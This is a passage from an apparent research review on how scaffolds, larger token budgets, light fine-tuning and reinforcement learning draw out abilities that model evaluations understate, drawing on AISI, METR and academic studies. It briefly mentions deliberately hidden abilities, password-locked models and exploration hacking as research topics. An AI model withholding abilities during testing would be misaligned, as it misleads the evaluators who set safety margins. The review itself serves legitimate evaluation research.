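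These results depend on the general scaffold that HAL uses for comparison, which requires the model to do everything, even search the web, by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the specialist scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline with no tools. They might look worse against a better general scaffold. The specialist designs could also fit their benchmarks so closely that they would do worse on other work.

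The 18 models have a range of release dates, but the researchers warn that they do not have enough data over time to say how scaffolds have improved or how much room for improvement remains. They expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, but do not present this as a finding.

### Why the results differ

Two of these comparisons tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, with different results. On CORE-Bench, the model scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but on METR's tasks it did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct. The versions of Claude Code may have differed slightly, but the difference in results must come mostly from the tasks or the scaffolds used for comparison.

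A weak baseline would explain much of the large gaps on CORE-Bench and GAIA. METR compared Claude Code with a scaffold that already worked well for Opus 4.5, whereas CORE-Agent may have suited that model badly. Starace's ReAct scaffold lacked the search tool and text editor that the planning scaffolds had. The large gaps are therefore evidence of how much the weaker scaffolds understated the models' abilities, but they don't show how much the better scaffolds still understate them. A tester who already uses a good scaffold has less reason to worry about a 36-point gap than one who uses a single standard scaffold for every model.

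How much a scaffold adds also depends on the task. A better scaffold can't add much when a model already solves nearly everything, as Qwen3.5-9B did on τ³-Bench, or when the model lacks the knowledge it needs. Scaffolds help most when a model can do each step but loses track of the whole task. The optimisation tasks, on which agents did better after a fresh start, may be an example. SWE-bench Verified tasks are mostly short bug fixes, and developers have had strong reasons to train models for that kind of work. This could explain why Chronos added only a few points, although it doesn't explain the larger gains in *HarnessX* on the same benchmark. Those gains came from a much smaller sample of 55 tasks, and from scaffolds that the system had tuned on those same tasks.

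A scaffold may also work unusually well with one company's models. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to fit Claude. The 4.5 models' results on CORE-Bench are consistent with this, but METR's results are not. Such a fit might help only on certain kinds of task, or Claude Code might have been a better scaffold than CORE-Agent.

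If companies do increasingly match models to their own scaffolds, outside testers who use a standard scaffold would underestimate each new model by more than the last. Testers who use the developer's scaffold would avoid this. The overhang could then grow for the first group while it stayed the same or shrank for the second, even if the amount of ability that the best elicitation missed did not change.

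### Why weaker models can't stand in for older ones

Most of these studies compare weak and strong models from about the same time. Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B are much less capable than the best models of 2026, but their developers had learned from years of work on chatbots and agents, and could train them to use tools and follow plans. A leading model from 2023 might score similarly on some test but respond quite differently to a modern scaffold.

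An example with invented numbers shows how comparing weak and strong models from the same year can mislead. Suppose that in 2024 a better scaffold adds 20 points to a weak model's score and 10 points to a strong model's. In 2026, the best available scaffold adds 30 points for a new weak model and 15 for a new strong one. The gap for the strongest model has grown from 10 points to 15. But because the stronger model gains less in both years, a reader who looked at each year separately could conclude that gaps shrink with capability.

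The four Claude results on CORE-Bench come closest to a comparison over time. Claude Code's advantage over CORE-Agent grew from 14 points with Sonnet 4 to 18 with Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.1, Claude Code scored about 10 points lower than CORE-Agent, but with Opus 4.5 it scored 36 points higher. The size of the gap between the two scaffolds thus grew in both product lines.

Anthropic released all four models within about six months, though, and the results come from one benchmark and one pair of scaffolds. If the gap grew because CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had begun to hold the models back, HAL's researchers could close much of it by replacing CORE-Agent. They responded to the result by considering scaffolds that suit particular models and asking other people to suggest better ones.

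## What larger inference budgets show

Some of the gains from better scaffolds come from using more computation, as when Chronos had two agents each write a fix. Testers can study that effect separately by keeping the scaffold the same and raising the token budget.

### How extra tokens improve results

With more tokens, a model can reason for longer before it acts, check its work, for example by running a program's tests, and fix what failed. It can also attempt the task again. If each independent attempt succeeds 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But somebody has to recognise the successful attempt, so repetition helps most where checking is easy.

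Long attempts reach the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. A scaffold can work around this limit with compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier part of its work and continues from the summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributes the improvement on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games to compaction and to letting the model keep its earlier reasoning. A tester who raises the token budget without settings like these may see no gain and wrongly conclude that the model cannot do better.

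### Why a fixed budget can hide more of a newer model

Suppose two models have these success rates on the same tasks. The numbers are invented.

| Token budget per attempt | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 40% |
| 10 million | 36% | 58% |
| 100 million | 37% | 70% |

The newer model leads the older one by 10 points at a budget of 1 million tokens and by 33 points at 100 million. Testing at the smaller budget therefore understates the older model's performance by 7 points and the newer model's by 30. If every tester used the smaller budget, the overhang would have grown even though their methods hadn't changed.

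The opposite can also happen. A third model might score 85% with 1 million tokens and 88% with 100 million, because it can solve most of the tasks quickly. The smaller budget would then understate its score by only 3 percentage points. Researchers have to run the tests to find out which case is more common.

### The AI Security Institute's study

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran such tests at AISI. Their main experiment, published in June, used three generations from each of two companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The models attempted five benchmarks:

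- TerminalBench, a set of jobs done by typing commands
- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of changes to real software
- FrontierMath, which has expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert questions from many subjects
- the hard part of HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions

The researchers also reused AISI's data on two cybersecurity tests. One has 71 challenges in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden "flag". The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. With these data, the study covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

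Each model worked in a simple ReAct scaffold with compaction. Each attempt was limited to 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the flag challenges and 100 million on The Last Ones. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a judge model ended the attempt if the last few answers were equivalent. In one condition the model learned only that its answer had been saved, while in the other it learned whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Each model attempted each task five times in each condition.

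The table shows the average gain from raising a typical published budget to the study's limit. Because the typical budgets differ so much, the last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Study's limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
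| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small mainly because the researchers measured it from a budget of about 7.3 million tokens, the top of the range used in published tests, which starts at about 0.9 million. The rate of 9.2 points is a rough estimate from a short stretch of the curve, but it suggests that tests at the bottom of the range miss a good deal of what models can do. AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, scores barely changed when the budget rose more than 600-fold, perhaps because the answers depended on medical knowledge that extra tokens couldn't supply.

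The two large gains are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues report them as 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on HLE. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is about 1.4 problems per model. Those problems were also public, and newer models may have been trained on some of them.

Some of the gain also depended on information that users often lack. On HLE, larger budgets added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when it wasn't. Even the second figure is generous, because the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, whereas a user without the answers would have to pick one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found good answers and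 then replaced them, and didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. A user who can run a program or test an exploit should therefore get most of the measured benefit, while one who asks an expert question in an unfamiliar field may get much less.

### Whether newer models gain more

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. The difference was weaker when the models got no feedback. At the end of each curve, the researchers measured the remaining improvement as

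rate at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

and treated anything below 1 point per tenfold increase as flat. By this standard, all six models were still improving at the end of TerminalBench and all ten at the end of the flag challenges. Even these large budgets therefore understated every model.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared the gains from different uses of compute with the models' release dates, using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of models and calculates

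τ = (pairs where the newer model gained more − pairs where it gained less) / all pairs

Six models make 15 pairs, so a τ of 0.6 means the newer model gained more in 12 pairs and less in 3.

| Benchmark | Longer attempts | Resubmitting without feedback | Resubmitting with feedback | Splitting the budget into ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag challenges | +0.94 | – | – | – |
| FrontierMath | +0.60 | −0.28 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
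| TerminalBench | +0.60 | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.73 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.33 |
| HLE | +0.07 | −0.47 | −0.07 | −0.47 |
| HealthBench | −0.07 | +0.33 | +0.20 | −0.47 |

For longer attempts, the gain is the average number of points added by each tenfold increase in tokens, measured from the budget where the model first succeeds on 5% of tasks to the budget where its score levels off. Newer models gained clearly more on the flag challenges and probably more on FrontierMath and TerminalBench. The other benchmarks showed little pattern. With six models, chance would produce a τ of 0.6 or higher about 7% of the time, so only the flag challenges, which had ten models, give strong evidence by themselves.

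Repeated submissions added between 6 and 17 points on average, but newer models tended to gain less from them on HLE and TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues think this is because newer models solve more tasks with their first submission, which leaves less room to improve. Newer models also gained less from dividing a fixed budget among ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

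A tester could therefore report that the measured gap is shrinking after studying only separate attempts, or that it is growing after studying only longer ones. The growth is harder to dismiss than the shrinkage, because newer models gained more from longer attempts than older models did on three benchmarks, even though the 100% limit on scores tends to reduce newer models' gains in percentage points.

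### Longer budgets and time horizons

AISI had first noticed the change in cybersecurity. For a long time, giving an agent more tokens rarely helped much, because models lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, dates the change to November 2025. Newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

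The later post expresses this as time horizons, defined here as the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

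For models released over the preceding year, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months with the smaller budget. If that figure held, the doubling time with the larger budget would be about 2.9 months, and the ratio between the two horizons would almost triple in a year. This faster growth is the most direct evidence that the measured gap at release has been growing. A developer who tested at 2.5 million tokens and set a safety margin by assuming a fixed ratio would have ended up with too small a margin.

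The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In AISI's analysis of horizons at the 2.5-million-token limit, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks. The analysis also found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks even with this small budget, so the suite could show almost no further gain from a larger one. These two models might gain a great deal from a larger budget on harder tasks, or they might need fewer tokens on all tasks.

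### Months of software work

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described for Redwood Research what agents could do with budgets far beyond those of most benchmarks. He built software to direct many agents and had them work on two programming projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. They completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code quality was low. One result came close to beating a fairly complex commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but probably worse than the best free program of its kind.

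His explanation is that the agents could easily check their work. They wrote tests, ran the program against them, fixed what failed and repeated this until the budget ran out. Without such tests, a larger budget mostly gives an agent more time to build on its errors. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of its steps. It has a 13% chance of getting through 100 steps without one (0.98¹⁰⁰). If tests let it catch and repair 95% of those mistakes, it has a 90% chance of getting through without an unrepaired one (0.999¹⁰⁰).

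Greenblatt estimated that the best public models had a 50% time horizon between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. This estimate assumed spending about as much on tokens and experiments as a human would cost. The horizon was about 20 times the one on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be about 4 times. He thought the horizon for 90% reliability was much shorter.

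Standard test scores barely reflect this, because few benchmarks include projects this long and most would stop the agent long before it finished. But Greenblatt doesn't attribute most of the 20-fold difference to poor elicitation. He thinks better scaffolds might help moderately on METR's tasks, but that the difference arises mainly because many of the tasks models still fail there are harder to check or to improve step by step. He did conclude that basic scaffolds understate models' ability on very large projects more than he had thought.

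This evidence is more informal than AISI's. Greenblatt didn't name the projects, and the amount of work completed is his own estimate. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes had to remind the agents of priorities or urge them to continue. But different prompts and settings gave similar results, so the results don't seem to depend on one lucky configuration. AISI also cites a published result that points in the same direction. In MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild an existing program from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't. The work would have taken an engineer weeks.

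The agents did not always do well on tasks that were easy to check. Greenblatt also gave them an easily verified AI research task that involved improving something already well optimised. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were poor at finding and choosing ideas. A larger budget might have produced more adjustments, but it isn't clear that it would have produced better ideas.

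### Cost as a limit on elicitation

The sceptic who asked Alfour for an example in 2025 excluded anything that needed an enormous amount of inference compute, as too inefficient to count. That rule is reasonable for an ordinary customer, but it may exclude the case that matters for a government or a criminal group that wants one particular result. The definition of the overhang includes a budget, so in practice it matters who would pay for the compute.

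A larger inference budget often costs little. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, far less than paying a skilled person for 14 hours of work. In such cases, testers used the low limit by convention, and attackers had no reason to keep to it. Testing is expensive mainly because it needs many runs. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550 per model.

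Costs do rise steeply on hard tasks. If each doubling of the budget adds 4 points, then 20 more points take five doublings, or 32 times the money. Irregular proposes judging this by

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

In AISI and Irregular's data, raising the budget for each attempt first lowered the cost per success and then raised it, as agents spent money on attempts that had already gone wrong. Suppose, for example, that $1 attempts succeed 1% of the time, $10 attempts 40% and $60 attempts 50%. The cost per success is then $100, $25 and $120, respectively. Someone with many similar targets would choose the $10 attempts, but someone who needed to complete one specific task might pay for the $60 ones.

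The main estimate of what heavy spending could achieve is a commenter's 2025 guess that spending as much as human wages, or more, on inference might bring abilities forward by 6 to 12 months. The commenter thought the cost would make this somewhat impractical, and based the guess partly on the returns to extra compute with existing methods, which looked unimpressive. As another participant objected, the fact that GPT-5's top setting was already expensive did not show that little room for improvement remained.

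In AISI's cyber results, a sevenfold increase in the horizon equals roughly 13 months of progress (4.7 × log₂ 7) at the doubling time measured with small budgets, or about 8 months at the faster rate that larger budgets imply. That is close to the commenter's range, but it costs perhaps $10 a run instead of a human's wages. This doesn't prove the commenter's estimate too low, because the commenter started from GPT-5's expensive setting, while AISI started from a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which many users may already exceed. The comparison also covers only cyber tasks, where an agent can tell whether its exploit worked; on HealthBench, heavy spending was equivalent to almost no extra progress.

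As token prices fall, more people can afford to use abilities that require many tokens. If $10 buys 5 million tokens today and the price drops by 90%, the same $10 will buy 50 million, which would raise success rates on tasks like the flag challenges. A developer that tested the model at release with only $10 worth of tokens would have missed this improvement, but testing with 50 million tokens would have revealed it. Testing with the larger budget matters most for open-weight models, because people can keep running them as computing gets cheaper.

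FrontierML, a set of 21 machine-learning tasks, gives agents money to spend on training compute and data. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reports in his newsletter *Import AI* that Claude Opus 5.5 raised the average score by 45.4 points with a budget of $10 per task and by 58.8 with $200. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, raised it by 25.5 and 29.6 points, and a human researcher by 56 and 66.1. The stronger model gained more from the extra money, as newer models did from extra tokens on AISI's cyber tasks, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

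### Models that succeed at default settings

The strongest models of late 2026 complicate this picture. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested models on measuring the thermal properties of a simulated material. Each model designed heating experiments, fitted the results with a simulator, and gave a range for each property that it was 95% sure contained the true value. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator left out some of the sample's physics, such as a glued joint inside it, and the models weren't told.

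The researchers scored each range by its width plus 40 times the distance by which it missed the truth, on a logarithmic scale. Lower scores are better. A score of about 0.01 is excellent, and a score above 1 means the range was confidently wrong. They compared each developer's default setting with higher reasoning settings.

| Model | Score at default | Best score at any tested setting | Improvement |
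|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 1.76 | 1.73 | 1.0-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.39 | 1.33 | 1.0-fold |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.35 | 0.12 | 11-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.097 | 8-fold |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.77 | 0.028 | 28-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.037 | 0.018 | 2-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.020 | 0.020 | None |

At default settings, Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true value 62% of the time, compared with 94% for Astra and 99% for Fable 5.2. At its highest settings, Opus 5.5 was no longer detectably behind Astra's default, so testing it only at its default would have missed an ability it had. But the Claude 5.5 models needed 13 to 31 times more reasoning to recover, and prompting was a poor substitute for that reasoning. Asking for wider ranges didn't help, and explaining the right strategy improved scores 1.6- to 2.5-fold but hardly changed how often the ranges contained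 the true value.

The measured gap was therefore largest for the models in the middle. More reasoning didn't help the models that couldn't do the task, and the two best needed little or no extra reasoning. AISI's results look similar. Newer models gained the most from a larger budget on the flag challenges, until Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly always succeeded with the small one. On any fixed set of tasks, a gap that grows for several generations may later shrink because the tasks have become easy. A saturated test can't show whether the gap reappears on harder tasks, which is what matters for the overhang.

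Weston and colleagues studied only one kind of experiment, so the models might rank differently on other scientific tasks. Each model's default setting also determines its inference budget, and developers choose these defaults for commercial reasons. At default settings, Fable 5.2 wrote about six times as many tokens as Astra. When the researchers compared the two at Astra's token count, Fable did worse than Astra.

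## What light fine-tuning shows about hidden ability

Giving a model a larger token budget doesn't change its weights, so any ability this brings out was already there. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so a higher score afterwards could mean that the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. The main clue to which happened is how much training the improvement took.

### Why a small amount of training is a clue

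When a few training examples improve a model across a whole subject, most of the ability probably came from pretraining. Similarly, if someone read 29 Portuguese sentences and then spoke the language fluently, a listener would conclude that they had already known it, or perhaps that they spoke Spanish and had little left to learn.

Researchers can keep the training light by using few examples or changing few of the model's weights. They then measure how much light training closes the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, much as they do with password-locked models.

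*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred 16-bit parameters hold 1,600 bits, as much as 200 characters of plain text, which is far too little to store a school subject. The pattern held across several kinds of task, model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

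If light fine-tuning recovers a high share of the improvement from full fine-tuning, anyone who has the weights could get most of the known improvement with very little training. The share doesn't measure the overhang, because full fine-tuning is only one method and the best achievable score could be well above the one it reaches.

Counting examples has the drawback that a one-letter answer and a ten-page proof each count as one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed measuring how much information the model absorbs from them. Just before the model trains on each example, they record the surprisal of the correct answer, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. Then, for n examples,

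excess description length = total surprisal during training − n × average surprisal on new examples afterwards

*Bits That Count* (2026) measured how much information models absorb during fine-tuning on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. It found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes only a single example. To see how the measure works, suppose a model guesses at random among four options, so the correct answer has a surprisal of 2 bits. If the model answers every later question correctly after one example, it has absorbed 2 bits. If its surprisal instead falls steadily from 2 bits to zero over 100 examples, it has absorbed about 100 bits. The final scores are the same, but the second case took 50 times as much information.

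This still isn't proof, because a model may lack only a small piece of information. A four-digit door code contains about 13 bits, so a model that can't open the door without it will succeed after one example, although it can't have known the code before. By this test, teaching a model the one fact or rule it lacks for a task will look like elicitation.

Answer format can also mislead testers, because a model may work out the right answer but write it in a form that the grading program rejects. Training on a few examples will fix that. Donoway and colleagues show with simplified models that learning a format causes a burst of early progress that is separate from learning the ability itself. A tester who stops training after this burst could mistake better formatting for a hidden ability.

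A model may still have an ability that light fine-tuning fails to bring out. In experiments with deliberately hidden abilities, such as those in *The Elicitation Game*, some methods missed abilities that others recovered.

### Twenty-nine examples and three sizes of model

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 pieces of reasoning written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered a substantial part of the reasoning performance that usually comes from long RL runs. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse, even though their validation loss showed that they had become better at predicting text held back from training. The small models seem to have learned to imitate R1's reasoning without being able to use it.

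One possible objection is that the large model simply had more parameters to adjust. The researchers therefore also trained it with a rank-1 LoRA, which freezes each of the model's weight matrices W and adds a correction built from only two lists of numbers, a and b:

new W = W + b × aᵀ

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-1 LoRA trains 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially with 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that, in a similar experiment on the same model, a rank-1 LoRA trained on R1's reasoning recovered 73% to 90% of the benefit of full fine-tuning on three benchmarks.

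*The Valley of Code Reasoning* (2025) examined distillation, in which researchers train one model on the output of another, and found that it made no difference whether the programming solutions in the training data were correct. If the training had mainly taught programming, wrong solutions should have done some harm. The models may instead have learned a way of working that let them use what they already knew. This evidence is weak, though, because a solution with a wrong ending can contain a lot of sound reasoning.

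The measured gap was almost nothing at 7 billion parameters and large at 32 billion. This could mean that larger models leave pretraining with more hidden reasoning ability. It could also mean that 29 examples from a very large model don't suit a small one, which might need simpler reasoning examples or many more of them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found gains from light training at different model sizes, so small models can benefit from it. The difference may be specific to long reasoning.

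Even if hidden ability grows with model size, the overhang at release may not. Developers now train models to reason before releasing them, so a 32-billion-parameter model released today would probably already show most of the ability those 29 examples brought out. In terms of the simple stock model given earlier, the experiment suggests that r, the hidden ability a new model adds, is greater for larger models. It gives no information about a, the share that developers find and build in.

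### Old and new base models after the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave old and new models the same fine-tuning, which is closer to a test of the trend. They used 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023. From about then, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. To compare models with equal pretraining compute, the researchers fitted

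accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here C is the pretraining compute, α is how fast accuracy rises with log C, and c is the point where scores start to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage. The paper estimated θ before and after fine-tuning every model on the same material. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, ARC tests school science, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

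| Test | Difference before fine-tuning, in points | Difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The older models gained much more from the training than the newer ones, which closed the gap between them. Some older models that had scored at chance level made double-digit improvements. Fine-tuning only half of a matched set of older models reproduced a similar gap, with the fine-tuned half scoring 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K.

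For MMLU, there is good evidence that this was elicitation. The usual test lists four lettered options and asks for a letter. The researchers also tried a version without the list, where a model's answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Before any fine-tuning, the older models scored within a point of the newer ones on that version, so they had about as much knowledge but were worse at multiple choice.

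GSM8K is harder to interpret. The fine-tuning made three passes over about 600,000 mathematics examples, or 200 million tokens. That is small compared with pretraining, but it isn't light training by the usual convention. Equal scores afterwards are compatible with the fine-tuning either bringing out ability the older models already had or teaching them mathematics that the newer ones had learned earlier.

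The study is limited evidence that the overhang is shrinking. The same training added less to the newer models, apparently because their developers had already built much of the benefit into pretraining. But the study used familiar tests on which developers had strong incentives to improve, and its newest models date from 2024.

The experiment also doesn't show that an old model could match today's best. The newer models lost their advantage only over older models with the same pretraining compute, and developers have since used far more. Someone in the 2025 thread had asked a broader question, whether the best models of six to eighteen months earlier could reach the current level with maximum elicitation. The improvement since November 2023 in the best score at a given amount of compute shrank about sixfold but didn't disappear. Newer models were also smaller for the same compute, and so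 cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion.

Heavier training also changed the results for small models. Older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining to beat chance on MMLU, but after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples they needed only about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times less. A tester who saw a small model score at chance would have been wrong to conclude that it was far from being able to do the task. This is a reason for caution about the small Qwen models, which researchers had given only 29 examples.

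### Whether reinforcement learning brings out ability or creates it

More recent experiments have applied RL to base models from 2024, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They show what a newer training method can get from an older model, though they weren't designed to compare generations. Whether the improvement counts as overhang depends on whether RL brings out abilities the model already had or teaches it new ones.

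Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose that RL raises the chance of success on each independent attempt at a problem from 0.1% to 50%. Judged on a single attempt, the model seems to have gained a new ability. But given 1,024 attempts, the base model would solve the problem 64% of the time. Before the RL, this ability was available to someone who could check answers and pay for a thousand attempts, but not to someone who could do neither.

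Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the main case that RL only brings out abilities the base model already has. They compared models with up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

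A wrong method can still give the right number in mathematics, so the researchers checked for lucky guesses by reading the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained a sound argument. The pattern was the same in programming, where tests are very hard to pass by luck. In a check on two problems, the base model gave high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have produced them itself.

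A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation from a stronger model can teach new ways of reasoning, whereas current RL makes a model use its existing ones more often.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked this question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. They paid most attention to ProRL, a method designed to keep RL productive over long runs. For its second version, the counts were:

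| Which model solved the question at least once | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 2,388 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Only the RL-trained model | 48 |
| Neither | 793 |

An earlier version of ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96% on hard puzzles about colouring the points of a network, but the models before and after training both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead at the largest budget tested, so training may have added some new ability. Some of these differences must also be due to chance, since a model that succeeds on average once in 8,192 attempts has a 37% chance of failing 8,192 times in a row. The comparison is also weak evidence about pretraining, because ProRL started from a model that had already learned from R1's reasoning.

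By contrast, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that RL extended what models with 7 and 32 billion parameters could solve on zebra puzzles, which give clues about who lives in which house. The paper suggests that such puzzles are rarer in pretraining data than mathematics and code. On competition mathematics, the larger RL-trained model had a higher pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, than its base model at every number of attempts. The paper also notes that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings.

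Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. Nobody outside a company knows exactly what its models saw in pretraining, so they pretrained their own, with 100 million parameters, on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied RL to problems of different lengths:

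- On problems of 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered, RL improved the first attempt but never pass@128.
- RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed.

RL also needed some relevant pretraining data. It could extend the model's skills to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, if simple problems in that setting had made up about 1% of the pretraining data, but it failed with 0.1% or none. Yue and colleagues may therefore have found no new ability because they tested mathematics and programming that pretraining had already covered well. Tiny models and artificial problems are very different from commercial RL, but this is the only one of these experiments in which the researchers knew what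 the base model had learned.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to push larger models past the limit of what they could already solve. As with exploration hacking, a model learns nothing from a problem during RL if every attempt fails. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of each model's ability, fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that edge, and then ran RL on suitably hard problems. They repeated this for three rounds. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

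The worked solutions came from a teacher, so the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that teachers extend what a model can do. But the two tests of elicitation give conflicting evidence about whether the ability was already there. Sixty worked solutions are very light training, which suggests it was, but the models had failed many of these problems in all 256 attempts, which suggests it wasn't. Repeated sampling is only one way to elicit an ability, though, so a few examples may have been enough to bring out some of what pass@256 counts as new.

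In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues tracked which features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's internal activity changed during RL. They found that RL mostly strengthened features linked to layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around an answer. They then added the strengthened features to the original model's activity without training it. Its score under strict grading, which required the right format, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL. Accuracy changed only modestly under grading that ignored format. Much of the early improvement thus came from the model presenting answers that it could already find.

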